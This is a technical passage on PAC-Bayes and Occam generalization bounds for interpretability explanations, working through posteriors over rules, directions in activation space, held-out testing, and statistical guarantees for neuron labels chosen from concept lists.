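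The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(e)}{P(e)}\right].$$

It is 0 if the posterior equals the prior, and it grows as the posterior concentrates on explanations with little prior weight.

David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s. According to Alquier, they applied only to finite or countable sets of hypotheses, and McAllester extended them to general sets later. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, give the bound in this form: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, for all posteriors at once,

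$$R(Q)\le r(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A tighter version, due to Matthias Seeger and Andreas Maurer, uses the divergence between two coins that already appeared in the Occam bound for explanations that are rarely wrong, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

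McAllester's form follows from this one by Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge 2(q-p)^2$, and is much looser when the explanations are accurate. With 10,000 inputs, a divergence of 80 bits and an average empirical disagreement of 0.02, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.056 in McAllester's form and 0.020 in this one.

### The proof

The proof in Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, first circulated in 2004, takes about half a page. It starts from a single explanation fixed in advance. For $n\ge 8$,

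$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}\Big[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(e)\|R(e))}\Big]\le 2\sqrt n.$$

When disagreements are 0 or 1, this average does not depend on $R(e)$. The probability of $k$ errors contains the factors $R(e)^k$ and $(1-R(e))^{n-k}$, and the exponential contains the same factors in its denominator, so they cancel. The remaining sum depends only on $n$, and Stirling's formula for factorials shows that it is at most $2\sqrt n$. Disagreements between 0 and 1 can only make the average smaller.

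Since the inequality holds for every explanation, it also holds on average over the prior. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the two averages can change places. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\Big[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(e)\|R(e))}\Big]\le \frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

Nothing after this point involves chance. The next step, called a change of measure, moves from the prior to the posterior. For any function $f$ and any $Q$,

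$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[f(e)]\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\big[e^{f(e)}\big].$$

We can rewrite the average of $e^{f(e)}$ over $P$ as the average of $e^{f(e)}\,P(e)/Q(e)$ over $Q$, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Setting $f(e)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(e)\|R(e))$ therefore bounds the average divergence under $Q$. Because kl is convex, its value at the averages $r(Q)$ and $R(Q)$ is no larger than that average, which proves the theorem. The researcher can choose $Q$ after seeing the sample because the only step that could fail does not involve $Q$.

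Earlier versions had $\ln(2n)$ where Maurer has $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. Maurer asked whether the term is necessary. He showed that the average in the first step is at least $\sqrt n$ for yes-or-no disagreements, so removing the term would require a different kind of proof. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, treated the question as still open. They proved that no bound proved in the standard way can be smaller, on average over samples, than the formula without the term.

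*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) derived a tighter bound than Maurer's inequality. This bound also implies a version whose margin depends on the observed variance, which helps when disagreements are fractions that vary little from input to input.

### One explanation or a million

If the posterior puts all its weight on one explanation $e$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(e))$, or $L(e)\ln 2$, and the theorem becomes the Occam bound with an extra term, $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. The extra term has the same effect as lengthening the description by 6 bits at 1,000 inputs and 7.6 bits at 10,000. For a 100-bit explanation and 10,000 inputs, it raises the margin from 0.060 to 0.062. The Occam bound is therefore the better choice for a researcher who has settled on one explanation.

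Spreading the posterior can more than make up for the extra term. Suppose a written rule takes 100 bits, of which 20 settle details that make no difference to its score, such as whether a blank line ends a sentence. Changing those details produces $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, with the same prior weight of $2^{-100}$ and the same empirical disagreement. If $Q$ is spread evenly over them,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln\frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-100}}=80\ln 2,$$

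which is 20 bits less than for any one of the rules. With 1,000 inputs, the margin is 0.177, where the Occam bound for a single rule gives 0.190.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) explains the saving in terms of codes. Sending one of the rules takes 100 bits. But if the recipient doesn't care which of the million rules arrives, the sender can use the choice among them to carry a separate 20-bit message, which recovers 20 of the 100 bits.

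Because of the extra term, a group with equal weights and equal scores gives a smaller margin than the Occam bound only if it has more than $2\sqrt n$ members, which is about 63 for 1,000 inputs and 200 for 10,000. More generally, if $Q$ is the prior restricted to some set of explanations and rescaled, the KL divergence is the logarithm of one over the set's total prior weight. The researcher can choose the set after seeing the sample, so they do not need to know in advance which details will not matter. The explanations in the set can make different predictions, because the bound uses only their average disagreement with the model.

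Adding less accurate explanations to the group lowers the divergence but raises $r(Q)$. An older bound by Olivier Catoni makes the best compromise easy to calculate. For any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance,

$$R(Q)\le r(Q)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\lambda\ln\frac1\delta+\frac{1}{8n\lambda},$$

and the posterior that minimises the right side has weights proportional to $P(e)\,e^{-r(e)/\lambda}$. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, give an example with two classifiers of equal prior weight and 500 inputs. One makes no errors on the sample and the other is wrong half the time. With $\lambda=0.01$, nearly all the posterior weight goes to the first, and the bound is 0.062 at 95% confidence.

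### Thresholds and directions

Some explanations contain real numbers, such as the threshold $t$ in the rule that a model refuses any request whose harm score exceeds $t$. If the prior is a continuous distribution over thresholds, each exact value has zero weight, and the Occam bound is infinite. We can avoid this by rounding $t$ to a fixed number of digits, or by using a PAC-Bayes bound with a posterior that covers a narrow range of thresholds.

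Suppose the harm scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the prior for $t$ is a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, and the posterior is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\tfrac12\big(m^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2\big).$$

For $m=1$, the divergence is 3.3 bits at $s=0.1$ and 6.6 bits at $s=0.01$. Halving a small $s$ adds almost exactly one bit, the same as one more binary digit of precision. A wider posterior has a lower divergence, but its draws differ more from the best threshold. If the scores are also Gaussian, a draw changes the prediction on about 1.9% of inputs with $s=0.1$ and about 0.2% with $s=0.01$. With 1,000 inputs, the extra 3.3 bits raise the margin by only 0.008, so the narrower posterior is probably the better choice.

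The same method works for a direction in activation space. While processing an input, a model has an internal state of perhaps 4,000 numbers, called its activations. A researcher may claim that a concept corresponds to a direction $w$ in this space. The decoder then predicts "present" when the activations have a positive dot product with $w$. Writing the 4,000 coordinates of $w$ at eight bits each would take 32,000 bits, which is too many for the Occam bound to be useful at ordinary sample sizes.

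Instead, let the prior be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, and let the posterior have the same variance but mean $cw$, where $w$ has length 1. The KL divergence is then $c^2/2$, which does not depend on the number of coordinates.

The required $c$ depends on how clearly the inputs fall on one side or the other. If the cosine of the angle between $w$ and each input's activations is at least 0.5 in absolute value, then $c=4.7$ is enough for a random draw to agree with $w$ on 99% of inputs, and the divergence is 15.6 bits. If the cosine is only 0.1 in absolute value, the same agreement takes $c=23.3$ and 390 bits. With 10,000 inputs, the margins are 0.031 in the first case and 0.118 in the second. So a direction that separates the inputs clearly effectively has a short description, however many coordinates it has.

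In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to a network itself. They initialise the network to carry out a known algorithm for recognising image textures exactly, then fine-tune it while keeping its parameters within a distance $\rho$ of their initial values. Under a stability condition, their PAC-Bayes bound on the gap between true and training error grows in proportion to $\rho$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of training images. The Gaussian formula suggests the same pattern, since the divergence grows with the square of the distance and the margin grows with the square root of the divergence. Their result concerns classification error, but the theorem would also apply to disagreement with another model.

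### From the average draw to one explanation

A bound on $R(Q)$ limits the true disagreement averaged over explanations drawn from $Q$. If $R(Q)$ is 0.10, at most half the posterior weight can be on explanations with a true disagreement of 0.20 or more, but a few explanations could still be wrong on every new input. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, point out that a patient needs one consistent diagnosis rather than a new random one at each visit. Readers of an explanation likewise usually want a single label or rule.

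*Occam's hammer* (Blanchard and Fleuret 2018, first published in 2007) gives a guarantee for a single random draw. In the simplest case, the search always returns a set of exactly $N$ explanations, and the researcher draws one at random. Each explanation $e$ in the language is assigned the failure probability $N\delta P(e)$ instead of $\delta P(e)$, so the expected number of explanations that exceed their limits is at most $N\delta$. Even if all of them end up in the returned set, they make up at most a fraction $\delta$ of it on average. The explanation drawn therefore exceeds its limit with probability at most $\delta$, where the probability now also covers the random draw.

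For the million equivalent rules, this gives the full saving of 20 bits without the term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. With 1,000 inputs the margin is 0.171, compared with 0.177 for PAC-Bayes, and it applies to one rule. This result requires the size of the set to be fixed in advance. If the size may depend on the data, or if the weights are unequal, the version Blanchard and Fleuret prove has an extra term of about $\ln n$, or 10 bits at 1,000 inputs. Their method works with any bound for a single explanation, including the binomial one.

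Other bounds for a single draw go by the name of *disintegrated* PAC-Bayes bounds. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) traces them to Catoni and to Blanchard and Fleuret, with more general theorems by Rivasplata and colleagues in 2020 and later by Viallard and colleagues. In the 2020 version, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(e)\,\|\,R(e)\big)\le\frac{\ln\frac{Q(e)}{P(e)}+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

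This is the Seeger–Maurer bound with the average of $\ln(Q(e)/P(e))$ replaced by its value for the explanation drawn. If the posterior is spread evenly over explanations of equal prior weight, the value equals the average. Otherwise the value varies from draw to draw, and Viallard and colleagues found that this made the bound harder to minimise by training. Their alternative bound uses a divergence that does not depend on the draw but is usually larger than the KL divergence. It also has an extra term, which adds about 0.002 to the right side for 5,000 inputs at 95% confidence. These bounds hold only if the procedure for turning samples into posteriors is fixed in advance, whereas the original theorem covers all posteriors at once.

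Replacing the average with one random draw therefore loosens the bound only slightly, but the researcher must accept whichever rule is drawn. Someone who redraws until a readable rule appears, or picks the most elegant of the million rules, is choosing deliberately. The Occam bound still covers that choice, but with the full 100 bits in its complexity term.

For a direction, there is a way to reach the centre of the posterior. Leblanc and Germain start from an identity. For a particular explanation $e$, let $a$ be the average disagreement of random draws on inputs where $e$ is right, and $b$ their average disagreement where $e$ is wrong. Then $R(Q)=b\,R(e)+a\,(1-R(e))$, and therefore

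$$R(e)=\frac{R(Q)-a}{b-a}.$$

Because the Gaussian is symmetric, at least half the draws agree with the central direction on any input. Where the central direction is wrong, at least half the draws are therefore wrong too, so $b$ is at least 1/2. Since $a$ is at least 0, the disagreement of the central direction is at most $2R(Q)$. If the draws for the direction with a divergence of 15.6 bits have an average empirical disagreement of 0.06 on 10,000 inputs, their average true disagreement is at most 0.076, and that of the central direction is at most 0.152. If 99% of draws agree with the central direction on every input the distribution can produce, and not only on the sample, then $b$ is at least 0.99 and the bound for the central direction falls to 0.077.

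The factor of 2 also applies to a majority vote among any group of explanations, but a vote of a million rules is practically impossible for a person to read. In experiments with voting classifiers, Leblanc and Germain obtained bounds up to twice as tight as those of earlier methods, though accuracy was sometimes lower. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes a related approach that gives each network its own posterior, chosen so that a bound on random draws from it also bounds the network itself.

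### Priors learned from part of the data

The KL divergence is small if the prior was already close to the posterior. A prompt that describes the task can help a language model supply such a prior. Data can also help if the researcher constructs the prior from one part of the inputs and computes the bound on the rest.

For the earlier direction, whose inputs have a cosine of only 0.1, a prior centred on zero gave a divergence of 390 bits and a margin of 0.118. A researcher could instead fit a direction to 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs and centre the prior there, with the same $c$. If the researcher then turns the direction by 10 degrees after seeing the other 5,000 inputs, the divergence is 12 bits and the margin on those inputs is 0.040. But testing the direction fitted to the first 5,000 on the same held-out inputs, without turning it or using random draws, would give a margin of 0.017.

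Lotfi and colleagues made this objection in 2022 about bounds for image classifiers. With priors that did not depend on the data, their bounds on classification error were 11.6% for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 58.2% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs). With priors trained on part of the data, the bounds fell to 1.4% and 16.6%. But the posterior barely differed from the learned prior, so the bound was little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to validation data. Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to a network trained on part of the data matched or beat earlier published bounds of this type. Lotfi and colleagues concluded that the tighter bounds do not explain why the networks generalise, because the learning took place while the prior was being built.

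Picard-Weibel and colleagues developed the objection into a set of theorems. They consider bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average empirical disagreement and its divergence from the prior, including the bounds of McAllester, Maurer and Catoni. They first prove that the best bound any posterior can achieve depends only on how much prior weight falls at each value of empirical disagreement, not on how many parameters the explanations have or how they relate to one another. They then prove that moving prior weight to explanations with lower empirical disagreement never makes the best bound worse.

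It follows that a good bound is impossible unless the prior already gives enough weight to explanations that do well on the sample. For Catoni's bound, a guarantee of $G$ requires a weight of at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\,e^{-2G^2n}$$

on explanations with an empirical disagreement of at most $G/(1-\alpha)$, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $G$ is below $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, no prior is good enough.

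Their example is a guarantee of 1.5% error on MNIST with 60,000 images and 96.5% confidence. For this, the prior must give a weight of more than $5.3\times10^{-12}$ to classifiers with an error below 1.65%. This weight is small, but a classifier that guesses at random would reach such an error with probability below $10^{-50000}$. If the prior sorted the digits perfectly into ten groups and assigned the ten labels to them in random order, the weight would be $2.8\times10^{-7}$, which is enough. With 20 perfect groups, each labeled at random, it would be $1.9\times10^{-20}$, which is far too little.

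Leaving aside the factor $\alpha$, a guarantee of 0.1 with 1,000 inputs at 95% confidence requires a group of good explanations with a combined prior weight of at least $2^{-24.5}$. The square-root form of the Occam bound also limits a description to 24.5 bits for a margin of 0.1. Spreading the posterior thus helps only by pooling the weight of good explanations. As the paper notes, tighter bounds have weaker requirements. With the Seeger–Maurer form, a group with no disagreements on the sample could have a combined weight as small as $2^{-142}$.

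Picard-Weibel and colleagues also recalculated 14 published results that used learned priors. In each case they took the centre of the prior, which had never seen the second part of the data, and applied an ordinary test bound to it. The test bound was smaller in 13 cases. These are some of them, including the one exception:

| Data set | Inputs in second part | PAC-Bayes bound | Test bound | Test error |
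|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.077 |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 0.223 | 0.229 | 0.221 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 30,000 | 0.0155 | 0.0120 | 0.0104 |
| CIFAR, 15-layer network | 18,000 | 0.167 | 0.156 | 0.149 |

The two bounds in each row apply to slightly different classifiers, because the posterior has also learned from the second part of the data. For Electricity, the benefit of that extra learning may have outweighed the looseness of the bound.

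The paper's main criticisms are that PAC-Bayes does not explain why deep networks generalise and that there is no natural prior over a network's parameters. Neither counts against a guarantee for a feature label, which only has to be valid and can use a language or a list of concepts as a reasonable prior. The table is a more practical warning that a researcher who has split the data anyway should calculate the plain test bound before trying anything more elaborate.

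### Holding data out

The alternative is to search on one part of the sample and test the winner once on the rest. The winner does not depend on the inputs held out, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without a prior. If the researcher reserves half of $n$ inputs, the held-out margin is smaller than the Occam margin on all $n$ when

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n/2)}}<\sqrt{\frac{L(e)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

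Squaring both sides and multiplying by $2n$ leaves $2\ln(1/\delta)<L(e)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)$, and so

$$L(e)>\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

At 95% confidence, the threshold is 4.3 bits. Holding out half the data gives the smaller margin whenever the explanation's prior weight is below $\delta$. At this confidence level, that includes every label on an equally weighted list of more than 20. The threshold does not depend on the sample size, and it is the same for the sharper kl form of the two bounds if the empirical disagreements are equal.

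If the researcher reserves a fraction $f$, the threshold becomes $\frac{1-f}{f}\log_2\frac1\delta$. For 1,000 inputs at 95% confidence:

| Share held out | Held-out margin | Smaller than the Occam margin above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.122 | 38.9 bits |
| 20% | 0.087 | 17.3 bits |
| 50% | 0.055 | 4.3 bits |
| 80% | 0.043 | 1.1 bits |

Holding out a tenth of the data usually gives the tighter bound, because even a short phrase takes more than 39 bits at eight bits per character.

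A smaller margin does not always give a smaller bound, because the Occam bound adds its margin to an empirical disagreement that luck has probably lowered, and held-out disagreement isn't lowered in this way. In the example of the thousand useless labels and 100 passages, the winner's empirical disagreement was 0.34 and its Occam bound was 0.56. Searching on 50 passages and testing on the other 50 would typically give a disagreement of 0.50 and a bound of 0.67. Luck lowers the winner's empirical disagreement most when many candidates are about equally good, and only slightly when one is clearly the best.

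The researcher can also combine the two methods. A search on half the data might produce ten finalists, which the researcher then compares on the other half with equal prior weights. With 10,000 inputs in total, this raises the held-out margin from 0.017 to 0.023 but lets the researcher use the held-out results to choose among the finalists.

Holding data out leaves less for the search to use, which the formulas don't account for. Foong and colleagues studied this effect for classifiers trained on 30 to 60 examples, where it should be large. They used simple artificial problems with one-dimensional inputs and optimised both the prior and the form of the bound for those problems, which favours PAC-Bayes more than real conditions would. PAC-Bayes bounds on the whole data set were then competitive with test bounds in the kl form, but test bounds calculated from the binomial distribution still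 gave better guarantees.

Fresh data for testing explanations is often easy to get, because a new test requires only new inputs, and ordinary text is plentiful. The Occam bound is useful mainly when fresh data is scarce. For example, an auditor may receive a rule that its author found by studying all 2,000 available case records, which leaves none for a new test. If the rule takes 60 bits in a code published before the records existed, the auditor can still state a margin of 0.106.

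A held-out set also stops being a fresh test once researchers use its scores to revise their explanations. The Occam bound still holds on the reused set, with a margin of 0.047 for a 60-bit explanation evaluated on 10,000 inputs. A single test on 10,000 fresh inputs would give a margin of 0.012, so replacing the set is better if new inputs are available.

In the remaining case, the search needs all the data. Suppose a model has shown a rare failure in only 60 recorded conversations, and we want to find which of about a thousand simple rules predicts the details of its behaviour in such cases. Using all 60 for both search and evaluation gives an Occam margin of 0.288, while searching on 30 and testing on the other 30 gives a margin of 0.223. Splitting the records is therefore worthwhile unless it raises the chosen rule's measured disagreement by more than 0.065, which it may well do with only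 30 conversations to search.

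## Neuron labels chosen from a fixed list of concepts

A common way to label a neuron automatically is to compare it with every concept on a fixed list and keep the best match. The list might contain objects, colours and textures that people have marked in a collection of images. Each concept is a function $c$ that equals 1 on inputs that show the concept and 0 on all others. The neuron is likewise treated as a function $f$ that equals 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. A similarity measure $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ scores how well the two match.

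Yan and colleagues describe neuron labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches a human concept, while labelling searches for a concept that matches a neuron. Both searches keep the candidate with the best score on a finite sample, so the same theorems apply. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues had already described their own labelling method in similar terms in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), although Yan and colleagues present the observation as new. Yan and colleagues added the guarantees.

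### The theorem and its corollary

Let $r(\delta)$ be the margin for one concept fixed in advance, so that the similarity on the sample, $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}$, differs from the true similarity by $r(\delta)$ or more with probability at most $\delta$. Theorem 3.1 of the paper extends this to a list $C$ of $|C|$ concepts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every concept on the list,

$$|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c)-\mathrm{sim}(f,c)|\le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right).$$

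This is the Occam bound with a uniform prior, $P(c)=1/|C|$, but it also covers similarity measures that are not averages over all inputs, as long as $r$ can be derived for them.

For accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.023. The bound includes a factor of 2 because it limits errors in both directions.

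The corollary needs both directions. It compares the chosen concept $\hat c$, which has the highest similarity on the sample, with the truly best concept on the list, $c^*$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,\hat c)\ge\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,\hat c)-r\ge\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c^*)-r\ge\mathrm{sim}(f,c^*)-2r.$$

In the example, the chosen label's accuracy is at most 0.046 below that of the best label on the list. If the researcher searched on half of the inputs and tested the winner on the other half, the margin for the winner's own accuracy would fall to 0.019, but the test would not show whether another label on the list was more accurate.

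For measures other than accuracy, $r$ can depend on the concept, and the corollary's $2r$ should then be $r(\hat c)+r(c^*)$. Because $c^*$ is unknown, a researcher has to replace $r(c^*)$ with the largest margin on the list. A few very rare concepts can make that margin too large to be useful for any concept on the list.

### Margins for five measures

Yan and colleagues give margins for five measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it. IoU (intersection over union) is the share of inputs on which the neuron fires and the concept is present, out of those on which at least one is true. They define recall as the share of inputs with the concept on which the neuron fires, and precision as the share of firings on which the concept is present.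 Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, swap these two names because they treat the label as a prediction of whether the neuron fires.

For IoU, recall and precision, the margin has the same form as for accuracy, but $n$ becomes the number of inputs in the measure's denominator. The paper's table gives these denominators as fractions of the sample, but the formula is correct only with counts, which the paper's derivation uses. For AUROC, $n$ becomes $\rho(1-\rho)n$, where $\rho$ is the share of inputs that show the concept.

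The following margins are for 1,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs at 95% confidence. The neuron fires on 5% of inputs, the common concept appears in 5%, and the rare concept appears in 0.1%. The overlaps between the neuron and the concepts come from the paper's simulations.

| Measure | Inputs that count, common concept | Margin | Inputs that count, rare concept | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.023 | 10,000 | 0.023 |
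| IoU | 700 | 0.087 | 501 | 0.103 |
| Precision | 500 | 0.103 | 500 | 0.103 |
| Recall | 500 | 0.103 | 10 | 0.728 |
| AUROC | 475 | 0.106 | 10 | 0.728 |

With a margin of 0.73, even a measured AUROC of 1 guarantees an AUROC of only 0.27, which is vacuous because an uninformative neuron has an AUROC of 0.5. Most of this margin comes from the concept's rarity. Only ten of the inputs show it, so the margin would be 0.43 even if the concept had been fixed in advance.

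The AUROC formula comes from Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2004), in *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*. AUROC compares pairs of inputs, and pairs that share an input are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. They used McDiarmid's inequality, which requires only that changing one input has a limited effect on the result. If $m$ inputs show the concept, changing one of them moves AUROC by at most $1/m$, and changing one of the others moves it by at most $1/(n-m)$. McDiarmid's inequality adds up the squares of these effects, which gives

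$$m\cdot\frac{1}{m^2}+(n-m)\cdot\frac{1}{(n-m)^2}=\frac1m+\frac1{n-m}=\frac{1}{\rho(1-\rho)n}.$$

For accuracy, the corresponding sum is $1/n$. AUROC therefore needs four times as many inputs as accuracy when half of them show the concept, and about 1,000 times as many when one in 1,000 does.

### Denominators that depend on the sample

Metrics such as precision have a random number of inputs in the denominator, but Hoeffding's inequality assumes a fixed sample size. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the calculation as rejection sampling. For precision, they discard every input on which the neuron does not fire and calculate accuracy on the rest.

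This is correct, although the paper leaves out a step. If we know only which inputs remain, they are independent draws from the distribution of inputs on which the neuron fires, so Hoeffding's inequality holds with their actual number as the sample size. The bound fails with probability at most $\delta/|C|$ for every possible number, and so also on average over those numbers. The failure probabilities of different concepts can then be added as usual, even though each concept may have its own denominator.

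Agarwal and colleagues take the same step for AUROC and note that it works only when the bound's failure probability is fixed. If the margin were fixed instead, the failure probability would depend on the random count, and its average would be hard to calculate.

The argument also assumes that the neuron's firing threshold does not depend on the sample. Researchers often count a neuron as firing when its activation is among the top 5% or 0.5% of activations in that same sample. Calculating the threshold from other inputs is safer and takes little extra work, because those inputs need no concept annotations.

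### Why high accuracy says little about a rarely firing neuron

Accuracy has the smallest margin in the table, but it is the least informative of the five measures here. The common concept agrees with the neuron on 96.0% of inputs and the rare one on 95.1%, although the common concept is present in 60% of the neuron's firings and the rare one in fewer than 2%. A label that is never present would also score well, as "never fires" did in the river example, with an accuracy of 95%. The common concept beats this empty label by 0.010, which is less than the margin of 0.023. On IoU, the common concept scores 0.43 and the empty label 0, a difference far above the margin of 0.087.

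Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this kind of problem. They took concepts known to match a neuron well and either removed half of the concept's positive labels at random or doubled their number by adding random inputs. Either change makes the concept a worse description, so a sound measure should give a lower score. In real networks, accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of neurons when labels were removed and for 70% when labels were added. IoU fell noticeably for 94% and 99.8% of neurons, and was one of five measures that passed both tests.

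Balancing the sample, as in the example of the river feature, solves only part of the problem. Balanced accuracy fell for 99% of neurons when labels were removed, but for only 54% when they were added. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 1,000 and a label matches it exactly. If the label is broadened to cover twice as many passages, it wrongly predicts firing on about one in 1,000 of the passages where the feature doesn't fire, so disagreement on the balanced distribution rises by only 0.0005. But on ordinary text, half of the label's positive predictions would be wrong. Researchers who report disagreement on a balanced sample should therefore also report how often the feature fires when the label predicts it will.

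AUROC, as Bykov and colleagues use it, has the opposite bias. It favours concepts that are too narrow, because it often stayed the same when labels were removed. Bykov and colleagues noticed this in their results and let users set a minimum frequency for concepts, which also keeps the margins small.

They also test each label for statistical significance at the 5% level. The test they describe treats the label as if it had been the only candidate, but their list for the ImageNet photographs contains 1,473 concepts before any are combined. If none of these were related to the neuron, about 74 would pass by chance. Dividing 0.05 by the length of the list gives a corrected threshold of 0.000034. Strong labels would easily pass it, but the test would still show only that the match is better than chance.

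### What the simulations confirm

Yan and colleagues checked the margins on artificial data with known true similarities. For the common and the rare concept in the table, they drew 1,000 samples of each size and recorded the error that 95% of the samples stayed below. Accuracy had the smallest errors for both concepts. For the rare concept, AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU, as the formulas predict. But for the common concept, AUROC had smaller errors than IoU, precision and recall, although its calculated margin is the largest. This can happen because the formulas give upper limits on the errors, and a measure with a higher limit need not have larger typical errors.

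A second simulation included the search over concepts. In each of 1,000 repetitions, the script created 1,000 concepts with frequencies between 0.01% and 10%, selected the one with the highest measured similarity, and compared its true similarity with that of the best concept. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for every measure. This supports the corollary's dependence on sample size, but the list always had 1,000 concepts, so the simulation did not test the dependence on $|C|$.

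The paper also proposes a bootstrap method, which repeats the labelling on 100 random resamples of the data and counts how often each label is chosen. This measures how stable the choice is, but a label can be chosen every time and still have an inflated score, because all the resamples come from the same data.

### Unequal weights and combined concepts

The length of the list has little effect on the accuracy margin. Yan and colleagues used one list of 1,198 concepts and another of 20,000 English words. With 10,000 inputs, the margin is 0.0232 for the short list and 0.0261 for the long one. Concepts can also be given unequal weights $P(c)$, as in the Occam bound, by replacing $\delta/|C|$ with $\delta P(c)$.

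Combinations of concepts add description length much faster. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, label neurons with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, count the formulas that such a search can reach when it adds one new concept at a time. With $o$ connectives, the number of formulas with exactly $k$ concepts is

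$$o^{\,k-1}\,|C|\,(|C|-1)\cdots(|C|-k+1).$$

With 1,000 concepts and the three connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, each further concept multiplies the number by almost 3,000, which adds 11.5 bits. A uniform prior over all formulas of up to ten concepts would give even a single concept a description length of 114 bits. It is better to give the formulas of length $k$ a total weight of $2^{-k}$ and divide it equally among them. This leads to the following margins for 10,000 inputs, with 700 of them in the denominator of IoU:

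| Concepts in the formula | Description length | Accuracy margin | IoU margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 bits | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 24 bits | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 36 bits | 0.038 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 61 bits | 0.048 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 124 bits | 0.067 | 0.253 |

For one neuron in an image classifier, Mu and Andreas found the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formulas with three and ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.12 and 0.17. The ten-concept formula showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, but not to football fields. With the prior in the table, this formula has a better guarantee than "bullring" if the IoU's denominator contains at least 1,300 independent inputs, and a better guarantee than the three-concept formula if it contains more than about 3,400.

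Some of the description length is unnecessary because different formulas can mean the same thing. The ten-concept formula joins eight kinds of place with OR and then excludes two concepts. Reordering the eight places and the two exclusions gives 80,640 equivalent formulas, and adding up their prior weights shortens the description length by 16 bits. Yan and colleagues also note that their bound does not use relations between concepts and that using them might tighten it.

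In their image experiments, Mu and Andreas calculated IoU scores over pixels, and neighbouring pixels are not independent. One photograph of a stadium can contain thousands of pixels on which the neuron and the label agree. A researcher therefore can't use the number of pixels as the sample size in these bounds, and would have to count each image as one sample or draw one random pixel from each image.

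The paper's language experiments used 10,000 sentence pairs, and each pair can count as one draw. For a gender-sensitive neuron, the paper reports a five-concept formula with an IoU of 0.123. The list had more than 4,000 concepts, so specifying such a formula takes at least 66 bits. With fewer than 1,640 pairs in the denominator, the square-root margin is larger than the score. With 1,000 pairs, the sharper form of the Occam bound still guarantees an IoU of about 0.045.

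Covering more inputs can also offset part of the penalty for a longer formula. Bykov and colleagues give three labels for one neuron, each with three concepts, scored on 50,000 photographs. The narrowest label covers three kinds of large vehicle, found in 0.3% of the photographs, and has an AUROC of 0.96. A broader label covers 0.7% and scores 0.92, and the broadest covers 1.6% and scores 0.82. If all three-concept formulas have equal weight, the guaranteed AUROCs are 0.66, 0.72 and 0.69, so the middle label has the best guarantee.

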